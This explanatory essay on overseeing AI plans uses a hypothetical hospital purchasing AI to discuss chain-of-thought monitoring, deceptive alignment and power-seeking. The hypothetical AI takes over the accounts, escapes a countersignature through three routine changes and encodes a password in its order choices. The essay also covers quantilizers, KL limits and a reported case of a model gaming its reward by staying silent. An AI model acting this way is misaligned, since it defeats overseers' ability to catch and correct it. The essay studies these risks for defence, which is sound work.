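OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less of its reasoning would have received fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI monitors actions as well as reasoning, so this may not explain much of the difference, but it makes the lower count harder to interpret.

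An incriminating chain of thought is still useful to an overseer. If the AI writes that it wants lasting control of the purchasing accounts, the pharmacist has an excellent reason to stop it. But reasoning that mentions only drug stocks should reassure her less than it would from a more monitorable model.

OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a *looped Transformer*, a design that runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper with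 Korbak, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it still aims to keep chains of thought monitorable, but that the results also show why it is important to have ways to audit a model's alignment besides reading them.

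## Can a plan be predictable and still misaligned?

Training an AI to make plans that the head pharmacist can predict doesn't guarantee that she would approve of them. She may predict a plan and the harm it does, or predict its early steps but not what the AI will do later. She may expect all the steps but miss their combined effect. The plan may also cause harm that neither she nor the AI thought of.

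### A harm that everyone foresees

Suppose the hospital scores its AI on how many shortages the hospital records each winter. Every November, the AI buys up the region's supply of a scarce antibiotic, and two smaller hospitals nearby run out. After three winters, the pharmacist can predict almost exactly how much it will buy. The AI does this because other hospitals' shortages don't affect its score. She would reject that reason, so the plan is misaligned. But the plan still passes a rule that only requires her to predict it in advance, because her forecast matches it.

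She can still refuse the plan because she dislikes it, but only if she looks at it. The obvious way to save her time is to have software show her only the orders that differ from her forecasts, but then she would never see this one.

Knowing more about AI could even weaken the rule. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that most plans that would achieve something hard involve acquiring resources. A pharmacist who has never heard this argument will be surprised by the account takeover, so the rule will reject it, but a pharmacist who believes the argument might forecast the takeover, in which case the rule won't reject it.

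### Predictable and legible

A plan can also be predictable because it suits several goals, including bad ones. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate predictability from legibility by the direction of the observer's inference. A *predictable* motion matches what she infers from the robot's goal, while a *legible* one lets her quickly infer the goal. (Their "predictable" is close to what Chakraborti and colleagues call "explicable".) Applied to plans, this gives two probabilities:

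- P(plan | goal) is how likely the plan is if the AI has that goal. It is high for a predictable plan.
- P(goal | plan) is how likely the goal is once the observer has seen the plan. For the AI's real goal, it is high if the plan is legible.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. Our friends expect our diaries to be in our usual scrawl, not the careful writing we use for other readers.

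One of their examples is a robot hand reaching for a green object with a red one nearby. They assume that the observer expects efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. In a simplified version of their model, P(path | goal) is proportional to e^(−*x*), where *x* is how much further the hand travels than it needs to for that goal. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that either object is equally likely, and watches the first half of the reach:

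| Path so far | *x* if the goal is green | *x* if the goal is red | Likelihood given green (straight = 1) | P(green \| path) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards green | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 55% |
| Bending away from red | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 82% |

Someone who knew the goal would expect the straight path, but it gives an observer little indication of which object the hand is reaching for. The bent path is less expected but makes the target much clearer. In experiments with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a robot often has to move somewhat unpredictably to convey its intent. Too much unpredictability makes people less sure what the robot is doing, so Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far a legible motion may stray from the expected one.

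A strict prediction rule could therefore exclude the plans that reveal the most about an AI's goal. Suppose the hospital's AI wants only to end the shortages. It could show this by asking the I.T. department to remove its access to the account credentials, which it doesn't need. The pharmacist hadn't predicted that request, so the rule would reject it.

### A plan that serves two goals

Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI wants lasting control of the purchasing accounts, and a 99% chance that it only wants to end the shortages. The odds of the bad goal are 1 to 99. The AI now proposes a supplier switch, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8 under either goal. Bayes' rule says that

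new odds = old odds × P(plan | control) / P(plan | end shortages)

= 1/99 × 0.8/0.8

= 1/99.

She predicted the plan well but learned nothing about the AI's goal. Even 500 successful switches will leave the odds at 1 to 99 if the probabilities stay equal under the two goals. She has good reason to expect another supplier switch next month, but no more reason than before to think that the AI doesn't want the accounts.

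The odds change when the AI does something that one goal makes more likely than the other. If it moves the accounts under its own credentials, and she gives that step a probability of 0.5 under the bad goal and 0.001 under the good one, the odds become

1/99 × 0.5/0.001 ≈ 5 to 1,

or about 83% in favour of the bad goal. If the step appears in a plan she reads beforehand, she can stop it. If the AI proposes one step at a time, or has been waiting for an opportunity, she may find out only when she can no longer log in. Testing might not warn her either, since a model that departs from its usual behaviour very rarely will probably pass.

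She could ask for more legible plans. Suppose an AI that only wants to end the shortages would ask to lose its access with probability 0.4, and one that wants control would do so with probability 0.05. The request would reduce the odds of the bad goal to 1 to 792. But an AI that knows how she reasons can make the same request whenever an honest one would, as long as it expects to get the access back later, which makes the two probabilities equal again. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same formalism to deception. A robot that can work out which movement makes its goal clear can also work out which movement suggests a false goal.

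Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about much of AI risk, but they largely agree that deceptive alignment is a problem. Yudkowsky warns of it in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that a very wide range of motivations would lead a capable enough AI to do well in training.

### Expected steps with an unexpected result

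The pharmacist can also foresee every step of a plan and still not see what the steps do together. Suppose the AI asks for three changes over a year. In February, it asks to add new suppliers to the list itself, because the paperwork takes weeks. In June, it asks the hospital to drop the countersignature on orders under £500. In October, it asks to split large orders into small deliveries, because the storeroom is full. She predicted each change, and many purchasing departments might make the same ones. Together, though, they let the AI add any supplier and keep each order under £500, so it can buy almost anything without a human signature.

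This would be a problem even if her forecasts were perfect, because none of them was about the combination. Checking every combination is also hard, since twenty permissions need only 20 separate reviews but form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. She would do better to keep a list of what the AI can do without anyone's approval, and ask how each new permission would change it. Her forecast of a permission's consequences has to include its effect on the AI's own powers.

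The plan is misaligned if the AI chose the three changes in order to escape the countersignature. If nobody intended the combination, the plan could still lead to an accident but isn't misaligned, even though the written plan is the same in both cases.

### Harm the AI did not foresee either

Suppose the AI lets a cheap injection run low on one ward. The night nurses borrow from the ward next door, which stocks a stronger version in an almost identical vial, and a patient gets too high a dose. The AI's data cover stock levels but not what nurses do at night, so its plan didn't account for this. The pharmacist could have all the information the AI had and still approve the plan.

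Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) makes the general point that an overseer won't find a harm by inspecting the AI's reasoning if the harm never figures in that reasoning. A commenter on the post distinguishes between harm an AI intends, harm it knows about but doesn't mind, and harm it doesn't foresee. Informed oversight could in principle reveal the first two, but not the third, because the AI doesn't know about it.

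Under Carlsmith's definition, a mistake like the vial mix-up isn't misalignment if the AI's goal was to protect patients. But suppose its only goal concerns stock figures and its reasoning leaves patients out. The harm is still unforeseen, but now it results from a goal the pharmacist would reject. She has some chance of catching this plan if she gets a true account of the AI's reasons, because she may notice that the account doesn't mention patients.

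Wentworth expects this kind of indifference to be dangerous on a much larger scale. He imagines a political dispute in which he works out which one or two officials will make the decision and goes to see them. His less capable opponents hold a small protest where the officials will never notice it. He doesn't need to deceive the protesters, because he can ignore them. He thinks a highly capable AI could ignore humanity in the same way.

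Buck, a commenter, replied that people will be looking for signs that an AI is gaining power. An AI that gains power without being caught has probably thought about what people will notice, and an overseer may be able to detect those thoughts. He also suggested asking the AI every few minutes whether people will be happy with the results of its latest proposal. Once the AI is capable enough to know, a false answer is probably deliberate.

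Wentworth doubted that the AI's answer would have much to do with the question. He thought nobody knew how to train the direct translator that the diamond vault needs, so the AI might produce the sort of text that usually follows such a question. The question also doesn't cover effects that people would dislike but never notice. The overseer could ask the AI what else she should ask, but then she would have to check that answer too.

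Buck's reply is convincing for the account takeover. That plan works only if the pharmacist can't reverse it, so the AI has to consider her at some point in its planning. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, pointed out that an indifferent AI would often have easier options, such as asking people for more resources. If it avoids these because they would expose it, it is thinking about the overseer. The reply doesn't apply to the vials, because that harm doesn't depend on people failing to notice something about the AI. But here the pharmacist may know more than the AI, and if she has worked nights on that ward, she might spot the danger as soon as she reads the plan.

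### Approving the consequences

The obvious remedy is to require the overseer to predict the plan's consequences and approve of them. This solves the antibiotic case if she counts the other hospitals' patients, and it gives her a chance to notice the permissions and the vials. If she can judge a plan well enough, the AI's goals may not matter.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, calls this route *output evaluation*. He asks how anyone could be even 50% confident that an AI they are about to launch will do something good. They might have checked its plan, they might understand how it thinks, or they might have seen it succeed at many similar tasks. He thinks all three methods are likely to fail for the task he has in mind, a *pivotal act* that would end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI.

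He gives two reasons why checking the plan would fail. The plan might be an enormous string of instructions that includes long strands of DNA, supposedly for making a protein factory that will build a nanofactory. People would struggle to confirm that it does this and nothing else. The plan might also branch. If the AI proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments and then decide what to do, people can't read the later steps, which don't exist yet. Approving the plan means trusting the AI's future judgement, so people still have to ask how it thinks.

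In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI capable of a pivotal act would use facts about the world that people don't know, so they couldn't work out all the results of its actions. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that domain. He concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by humans.

This relies on a very strict standard, which even a supplier switch would fail. The pharmacist only needs to know enough to rule out unacceptable effects. But the standard is harder to relax when someone may be deliberately hiding an effect, and Yudkowsky notes that we couldn't fully check the plans of someone as clever as us who was trying to fool us.

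### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because checking is much easier than producing in virtually every area of research and development. He also rejects the idea that everything depends on one pivotal act. AIs could reduce the danger by contributing to alignment research or by demonstrating the risks convincingly, so people could check many smaller pieces of work. (He adds that his own hopes for alignment don't mainly rest on this argument.)

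In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano disagree mainly about whether checking is generally easy. When he imagines that it is, most of his other views become similar to Christiano's.

Many everyday examples support Christiano's side. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it works. Someone who couldn't design a computer chip can still run programs on one. But in these examples, people are only checking whether a thing does its job. Users can see that the site loads their photos, but not whether it is also selling the photos. The account takeover would pass the same sort of test, because the shortages do end.

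Computer science also has tasks that are trivial to do but impossible to check in general. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An overseer can send back any program that isn't obviously fine and ask for a clearer one. The pharmacist can do the same with plans, but she still has to worry about plans that look obviously fine and aren't.

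Such flaws can go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody intends them. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, for eleven years before someone found the mistake. Reviewers of scientific papers also miss some errors.

It may be enough for people to recognise a plan's flaw once someone points it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. One defender of checking looked at some entries and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody showed it to them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues that people miss many bugs when they read code, but can easily tell whether another model is right when it points to a line and names an input that breaks it.

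The pharmacist would then depend on a critic able and willing to find the problem. There may also be flaws that nobody could explain to her. She wouldn't have heard of these, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on AI coding agents, argues that verifying the agents' work has become harder than producing it. Any automatic check is only a stand-in for what people want, and training an AI to pass it widens the gap between the two.

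Even a very good check can fail if most of the plans it sees are bad. Suppose the pharmacist accepts every good plan and mistakenly accepts 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| Good plans | Bad plans | Bad plans she accepts | Share of accepted plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1 | 999 | about 10 | about 91% |

Wentworth raises a similar worry in the paraphrased conversation. He thinks most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining power in ways that are bad for people, so the hard part is finding a harmless one to check. He thinks people instead imagine asking an AI for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

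A commenter replied that the same argument would apply to beating a chess grandmaster, which programs do without seizing power. He asked at what point between chess and taking over the galaxy the argument starts to hold, and nobody gave a precise answer. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how much it involves the real world. Ordering saline involves the real world but isn't very hard. A trained AI also doesn't pick at random from all the plans that would work, and most of its proposals might resemble ones that people have made. So Yudkowsky could be right about pivotal acts, and the pharmacist could still check ordinary purchasing plans successfully.

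### How much skill does a disguise take?

An AI that can make a working plan may not be able to disguise a bad one. Consider three things the hospital's AI might try to write:

- a plan that looks as if it will end the shortages but won't
- a plan that will end the shortages
- a plan that will give the AI lasting control but looks like a plan to end the shortages.

The useless but convincing plan is probably the easiest to produce, because it only has to be persuasive. The disguised plan seems the hardest, because it has to work and hide its purpose. If a disguised plan takes much more skill than an honest one, there will be a period in which AIs are useful and their bad plans are easy to recognise. The main risk in that period would be wasting money on plans that don't work, and the hospital could identify those with a small trial.

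Nobody seems to know how long that period would last. It might be short for plans like the account takeover, which achieves the pharmacist's goal and the AI's at the same time. The AI only has to take a real plan and add a line about credentials, perhaps with a note that this will speed up ordering. The AI needs much more skill to disguise a plan that would make the shortages worse.

The commenter who raised the chess example also argued that an AI might surpass people at science while still being comparatively bad at taking over, because evolution has shaped people for the kind of work that builds civilisations rather than for mathematics. Another participant was more pessimistic about business, because an AI that has learned to outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. In hospital purchasing, forecasting the demand for saline teaches an AI little about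 deception, but haggling with wholesalers might teach it more.

### Which plans does each requirement exclude?

The table assumes that the pharmacist refuses any plan whose consequences or reasons she knows and dislikes.

| Misaligned plan | Prediction in advance | Prediction of consequences | Understanding of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys up the antibiotic, as everyone expected | Not excluded | Excluded, if she counts the other hospitals | Excluded, if the account is true |
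| Switches suppliers now and takes the accounts later | Switches not excluded | Excluded only if the takeover is in the plan she reviews | Excluded, if the account is true |
| Escapes the countersignature through three routine changes | Not excluded | Excluded, if she considers the changes together | Excluded, if the account is true |
| Lets a drug run low without a thought for patients | Excluded only if it surprises her | Excluded, if she knows the ward well enough | Excluded, if she notices that patients are missing from the account |

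Prediction doesn't reliably exclude any of these plans, because it only catches surprises. It would be more useful with a forecaster model that would never take the accounts itself, since a takeover would then be very unlikely by that model's standards. Requiring the pharmacist to approve both the consequences and the reasons gives her two chances to catch each plan. An AI can still pass both checks if it lies about its reasons and leaves the takeover out of the plan.

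## Does staying close to a weaker, trusted model limit the harm?

If the hospital has a trusted model that would almost never take over the purchasing accounts, it can use that model to constrain its AI as well as to spot surprises. It can forbid the AI to give any plan a much higher probability than the trusted model does. This provably limits the chance that the AI takes over the accounts, and nobody has to recognise a bad plan or list the kinds of harm to avoid.

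Let *S*(*x*) be the probability that the strong AI chooses plan *x*, *T*(*x*) the probability that the trusted model chooses it, and *h*(*x*) the harm it does, which is zero or more. If *S*(*x*) ≤ *k* × *T*(*x*) for every plan, then

strong AI's expected harm = sum of *S*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

≤ sum of *k* × *T*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) = *k* × trusted model's expected harm.

Suppose the trusted model has a one in a million chance of choosing a catastrophic plan. If *k* is 1,000, the strong AI's chance of choosing one is at most one in a thousand. This limit holds whatever the AI's goals are, as long as something outside the AI enforces the cap. It also covers harms that nobody has thought of, such as the mix-up between two similar vials.

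The proof works only if harm is never negative, because otherwise good effects could cancel bad ones. Suppose half of the trusted model's plans save ten lives each and the other half kill ten people each. Its average harm would be zero, and so would *k* times that average, but with a *k* of 2 the AI could choose only the plans that kill people. The hospital therefore has to count the trusted model's harm without subtracting the good it does.

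### The best fraction of a trusted model's plans

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described an AI that obeys this cap. Her *quantilizer* ranks the plans in a trusted distribution by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction of that distribution. If it uses the top 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

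Suppose the hospital scores plans only by the share of shortages they prevent:

| Plan | Shortages prevented | Trusted model | Quantilizer (top 10%) | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 95% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Bigger stocks of scarce drugs | 70% | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Supplier switch | 60% | 36% | about 60% | 0% |
| No change | 0% | about 60% | 0% | 0% |

The takeover scores best, so an AI that maximises the score always chooses it. The quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 times, and otherwise picks a plan that prevents most of the shortages. It is also unlikely to hand the job to a second AI that maximises the score, if the trusted model would rarely do so.

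*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. You can safely take an apple at random without checking any of them, but it isn't safe to search the heap for the most extreme apple.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that using the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of using the trusted distribution itself, and using the top 1% at most 100 times. Quantilizing also gets the best expected score of any method with the same guarantee. A method that scored higher would have to give some plan a probability above the cap, and all the harm might come from that plan.

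A simple way to get a similar guarantee is to draw 1,000 plans from the trusted model and carry out the best one. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, and its chance of being drawn at least once in 1,000 tries is at most 1,000 times its chance in a single draw.

### What the cap costs

The cap restricts good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose the trusted model gives the reordering scheme a one-in-a-million chance. With a *k* of 1,000, the AI can choose it at most one time in a thousand. For the AI to choose it 90% of the time, *k* must be at least 900,000, and the guarantee then allows a probability of catastrophe as high as 0.9.

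The hospital would do better with a trusted model that gives the takeover a much smaller chance than the scheme. If the trusted model gave the takeover a one-in-a-trillion chance, even a *k* of a million would limit the AI's chance of it to one in a million. If the trusted model gave it zero chance, no *k* could raise that. So the trusted model needs to give good plans a non-negligible probability and terrible ones almost none, which is hard for a model weaker than the AI.

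Shah and colleagues expect that making an AI optimise less hard will significantly reduce its performance, because it limits the AI's planning everywhere. They doubt that methods for doing this will be worth the loss in performance.

The guarantee is based on the worst case, though, where the AI puts its extra probability on harmful plans. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of a safe policy to estimate how an AI would actually behave under a looser cap. Suppose 10 of the trusted model's last 1,000 plans caused a shortage. A *k* of 5 guarantees only that the AI's shortage rate will be at most 5%. But if the AI is half as likely as the trusted model to choose each of those ten plans, reweighting the records gives an estimate of 0.5%.

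The user states how much risk is tolerable, and the method finds a cap to match. It starts with the strictest cap and loosens it only while every cap so far has stayed within the tolerance, after a safety adjustment. Simply taking the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk happens to look lower in the records than it is. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that nobody could make.

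This works best for harms common enough to appear in the records. If one in a million plans leads to a takeover, a log of 10,000 plans would almost certainly contain no takeovers, so the hospital couldn't use it to find out whether the AI makes them more likely.

### A small factor at every step

The cap has to apply to whole plans. Suppose the hospital instead lets each step be up to 1.1 times as likely as under the trusted model. Over 1,000 steps, that allows

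*k* = 1.1^1,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^41,

which makes the guarantee useless. An AI could stay within this limit by always taking a step to which the trusted model gives a 91% chance. No single step would look odd, but the trusted model would follow the whole plan only about once in 10^41 attempts. To keep *k* at 1,000 for the whole plan, the hospital would have to limit the factor at each step to about 1.007.

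A limit at each step can be enough if each order causes harm independently of the others. The total expected harm is then at most 1.1 times the trusted model's. But harm can also come from a combination of steps, as when three routine permissions let the AI avoid the countersignature. Similarly, if the AI splits 40 orders between two wholesalers, it could use its choices to reveal a five-character password for the purchasing accounts to someone who sees the orders. If the trusted model would choose between the wholesalers with equal probability, each of the AI's choices is only twice as likely as under the trusted model, but the whole sequence is about a trillion times as likely. MIRI warns in its summary of Taylor's paper that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

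Developers usually limit an average instead of capping every plan. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise its *KL divergence* from an earlier version. This is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) that scored the forecasts in Turner's test, with *p* now the new model's probability and *q* the earlier one's. A cap of *k* on every plan keeps the divergence at or below ln *k*, but a low divergence doesn't cap every plan. If an AI raises the takeover's chance from one in a million to 1% and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is only

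0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats,

although the takeover is now 10,000 times as likely.

Some recent work tries to reduce reward hacking without this penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty helped with an ordinary learned reward, but that models did better without it when the reward was deliberately cautious. If the hospital worries about harms that the reward doesn't measure, it would still want to limit how far its AI can stray.

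### When nobody knows which model to trust

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. Suppose the hospital has three models and believes that at least two are safe. The method works in rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and draw a plan from it.
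2. Ask all three models how likely they were to produce that plan.
3. Accept the plan with probability equal to the average of the two smallest answers divided by the average of all three.
4. If no plan passes within *R* rounds, give no answer.

If the three models assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to a supplier switch, the switch passes with probability 0.25/0.3, or about 83%. If one model assigns the takeover a probability of 0.5 and the other two assign it one in a million, the takeover passes about six times in a million.

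In one round, the chance of drawing and accepting a given plan is the average of the two smallest probabilities the models give it. This is at most the average for the two safe models, so over *R* rounds the risk is at most *R* times their average risk. This is the earlier guarantee with *R* in place of *k*.

The researchers tested the method with three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. With one round, it gave no answer for 37% of the prompts, but with four rounds it answered all of them. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the unsafe source was certain to produce its own image, which made it stand out.

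Separately trained language models may agree much less. Kalai and colleagues say that the overlap between two harmless models may shrink exponentially as their outputs get longer, in which case the method would nearly always give no answer. The method is better suited to yes/no decisions and tightly specified answers, so it might work for a standard order form but not for a year's purchasing strategy. The risk also adds up over repeated use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls the method too fragile and impractical to deploy, and proposes a variant that gives less weight to models it identifies as unsafe.

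### An imitation is a weaker anchor than the original

A trusted distribution can also come from a model trained to imitate a trusted person. Language models start out much like this, since they first learn to predict text that people wrote. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to an imitator is much less safe than staying close to the person.

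Suppose the pharmacist would never lock her colleagues out of the accounts. A model trained on her records might still reasonably give the lockout a probability of one in a thousand, because the records contain no occasion when she had the chance and refused. An AI with a *k* of 1,000 could then lock everyone out every time. The guarantee still holds, but it only limits the AI's risk to a multiple of the imitator's risk, which is far higher than the pharmacist's.

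Training does little to correct this. An imitator's loss rises sharply when it gives a tiny probability to something the person it imitates does, but rises by only about 0.001 nats when it gives a probability of 0.001 to something she never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter ones more weight. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. Their argument goes roughly like this:

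1. Take any hypothesis about how the pharmacist behaves.
2. Change it to say that she behaves this way until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever maximises the AI's reward.
3. Her records fit both versions equally well, because the event isn't in them.
4. If the change takes 20 bits to describe, the new version keeps at least 1/2^20 of the old one's weight, or about one in a million.
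5. The AI can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximising reward with a *k* of about a million, however long it goes on afterwards.

A real description would need far more than 20 bits, but long-running AIs also tend to have large allowances. An average of 0.095 nats a step, which corresponds to the factor of 1.1, adds up to 95 nats over 1,000 steps. If the developer limits only the total, the AI can use nearly all of it at the start. That is enough for a change of about 137 bits, or 17 characters of code. This is probably too short to describe a dangerous planner, but 100,000 steps would allow 1,700 characters.

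More data helps only a little. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They note that self-driving car developers keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy of Mixtral played a student, while an AI trained from Mixtral played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

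With a limit of 20 nats, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave its empty replies 0.5 out of 1 for being neutral. The AI used most of the 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the AI stayed silent only some of the time.

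GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat AI's in 89% of cases, and to the 10-nat AI's in 85%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If so, the AI's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the model imitating them. The silences were no less frequent when conversations were longer but the total allowance stayed the same. The researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

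The teacher's silence was not catastrophic, and it was simple for reasons particular to this case, so the argument's claim that reward-maximising plans are generally simple remains untested. But the experiment does support the claim that an AI can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, and keep it there with little further divergence from the imitator.

### An imitator that asks for help

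The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask for help. Here is an example with three equally plausible hypotheses about what the pharmacist will do next:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Ordinary imitator (average) | Pessimistic imitator (lowest) |
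|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder as usual | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Switch suppliers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.147 | 0.10 |
| Lock colleagues out | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ask her | | | | | 0.10 |

With a *k* of 300, an AI tied to the ordinary imitator could lock everyone out every time, while one tied to the pessimistic imitator never could. If one of the surviving hypotheses is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the pharmacist does, so limiting how far the AI can depart from the imitator also limits how far it can depart from her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had earlier proved that the requests for help become rare over time.

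Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Several imitators trained in different ways might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the imitators could miss the hypothesis that matters. They expect the method to allow AIs to perform somewhat better than people, but not as well as possible.

### Is an imitator safe by itself?

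A model that is a poor anchor for a stronger AI may still be safe to run on its own. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of people, which training discourages.

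Cohen is the first author of both papers, and their positions are compatible. An imitator with a one in a million chance of doing something terrible will rarely do it by itself, but an AI with a *k* of a million could do it every time.

One of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first by mistake. They reply that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and a model that behaves like a person in most situations but plans perfectly in a few would be oddly complicated. The proof about unprecedented events relies on such a model. The model gets little weight, but that is no longer reassuring if another AI searches for it.

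Another objection is that a deceptively aligned agent might form inside the imitator and wait for a chance to act. The agent would have to let the rest of the network imitate people throughout training. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would therefore contribute nothing to the imitation, and they expect training to replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and that it is harder to make if the agent shares weights with the part of the network that does the imitating.

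### Asking for an unlikely text

A text predictor may also predict what a non-human author would write. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider prompting a model for work that people are very unlikely to produce today, such as a full solution to the AI alignment problem. The model has to infer what sort of world would contain such a text. It might infer, for example, that a malign superintelligence wrote it, and then predict what that superintelligence would write.

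Suppose the predictor thinks there is a one in a million chance that a malign AI wrote any given document. For an ordinary report, which people and AIs are equally likely to write, the chance stays at one in a million. But suppose the document contains a solution that a human author would produce with probability one in a billion, and a malign AI with probability one in a hundred. The odds that the AI wrote it are then

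(1/1,000,000 × 1/100) / (1 × 1/1,000,000,000) = 10 to 1.

The prompt has the same drawback as a large *k*. If the predictor gives some kind of text a one-in-a-million chance, then asking only for that kind makes each such text a million times as likely, including the dangerous ones.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a related story in which an imitator comes to believe that it is writing about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They reply that the imitator would write what a human novelist would, and human novelists don't know how to take over the world. This assumes that people wrote all the training data. Today's web also contains a great deal of text by AIs, so a model trained on it has reason to predict what AIs would write, as well as what people would write about them.

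Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictor what an AI would say, and recommend asking for human work instead. They also suggest removing from the training data whatever makes the request seem implausible. Despite the risks, they think carefully prompting predictors is the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from a language model. The hospital could follow this advice by asking for the plan an excellent pharmacist would write after a month's study, since the predictor can easily attribute that plan to a person. Asking for a plan that permanently ends every shortage would be riskier.

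## Can each model vouch for a slightly stronger one?

An AI that stays close to an excellent pharmacist's work will never get far ahead of her. If the hospital wants a much more capable AI, it could try to build one in small steps. The head pharmacist would check an AI simple enough for her to understand, that AI would check a slightly more capable one, and so on, until the last AI in the chain made plans she couldn't follow at all.

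Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, worked out this idea in a 2007 manuscript and summarised it the next year in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008). He argued that limited humans could guide a supremely intelligent AI, though he admitted that this seems ridiculous. At each step, the most advanced AI checks whether it can be trusted, and so does a chain of lesser AIs leading down to people. The top AI then works out what would follow from various moral systems, and people decide which results they would accept. Armstrong thought this suited people, who often can't foresee the consequences of a decision but are good at judging them once they know them.

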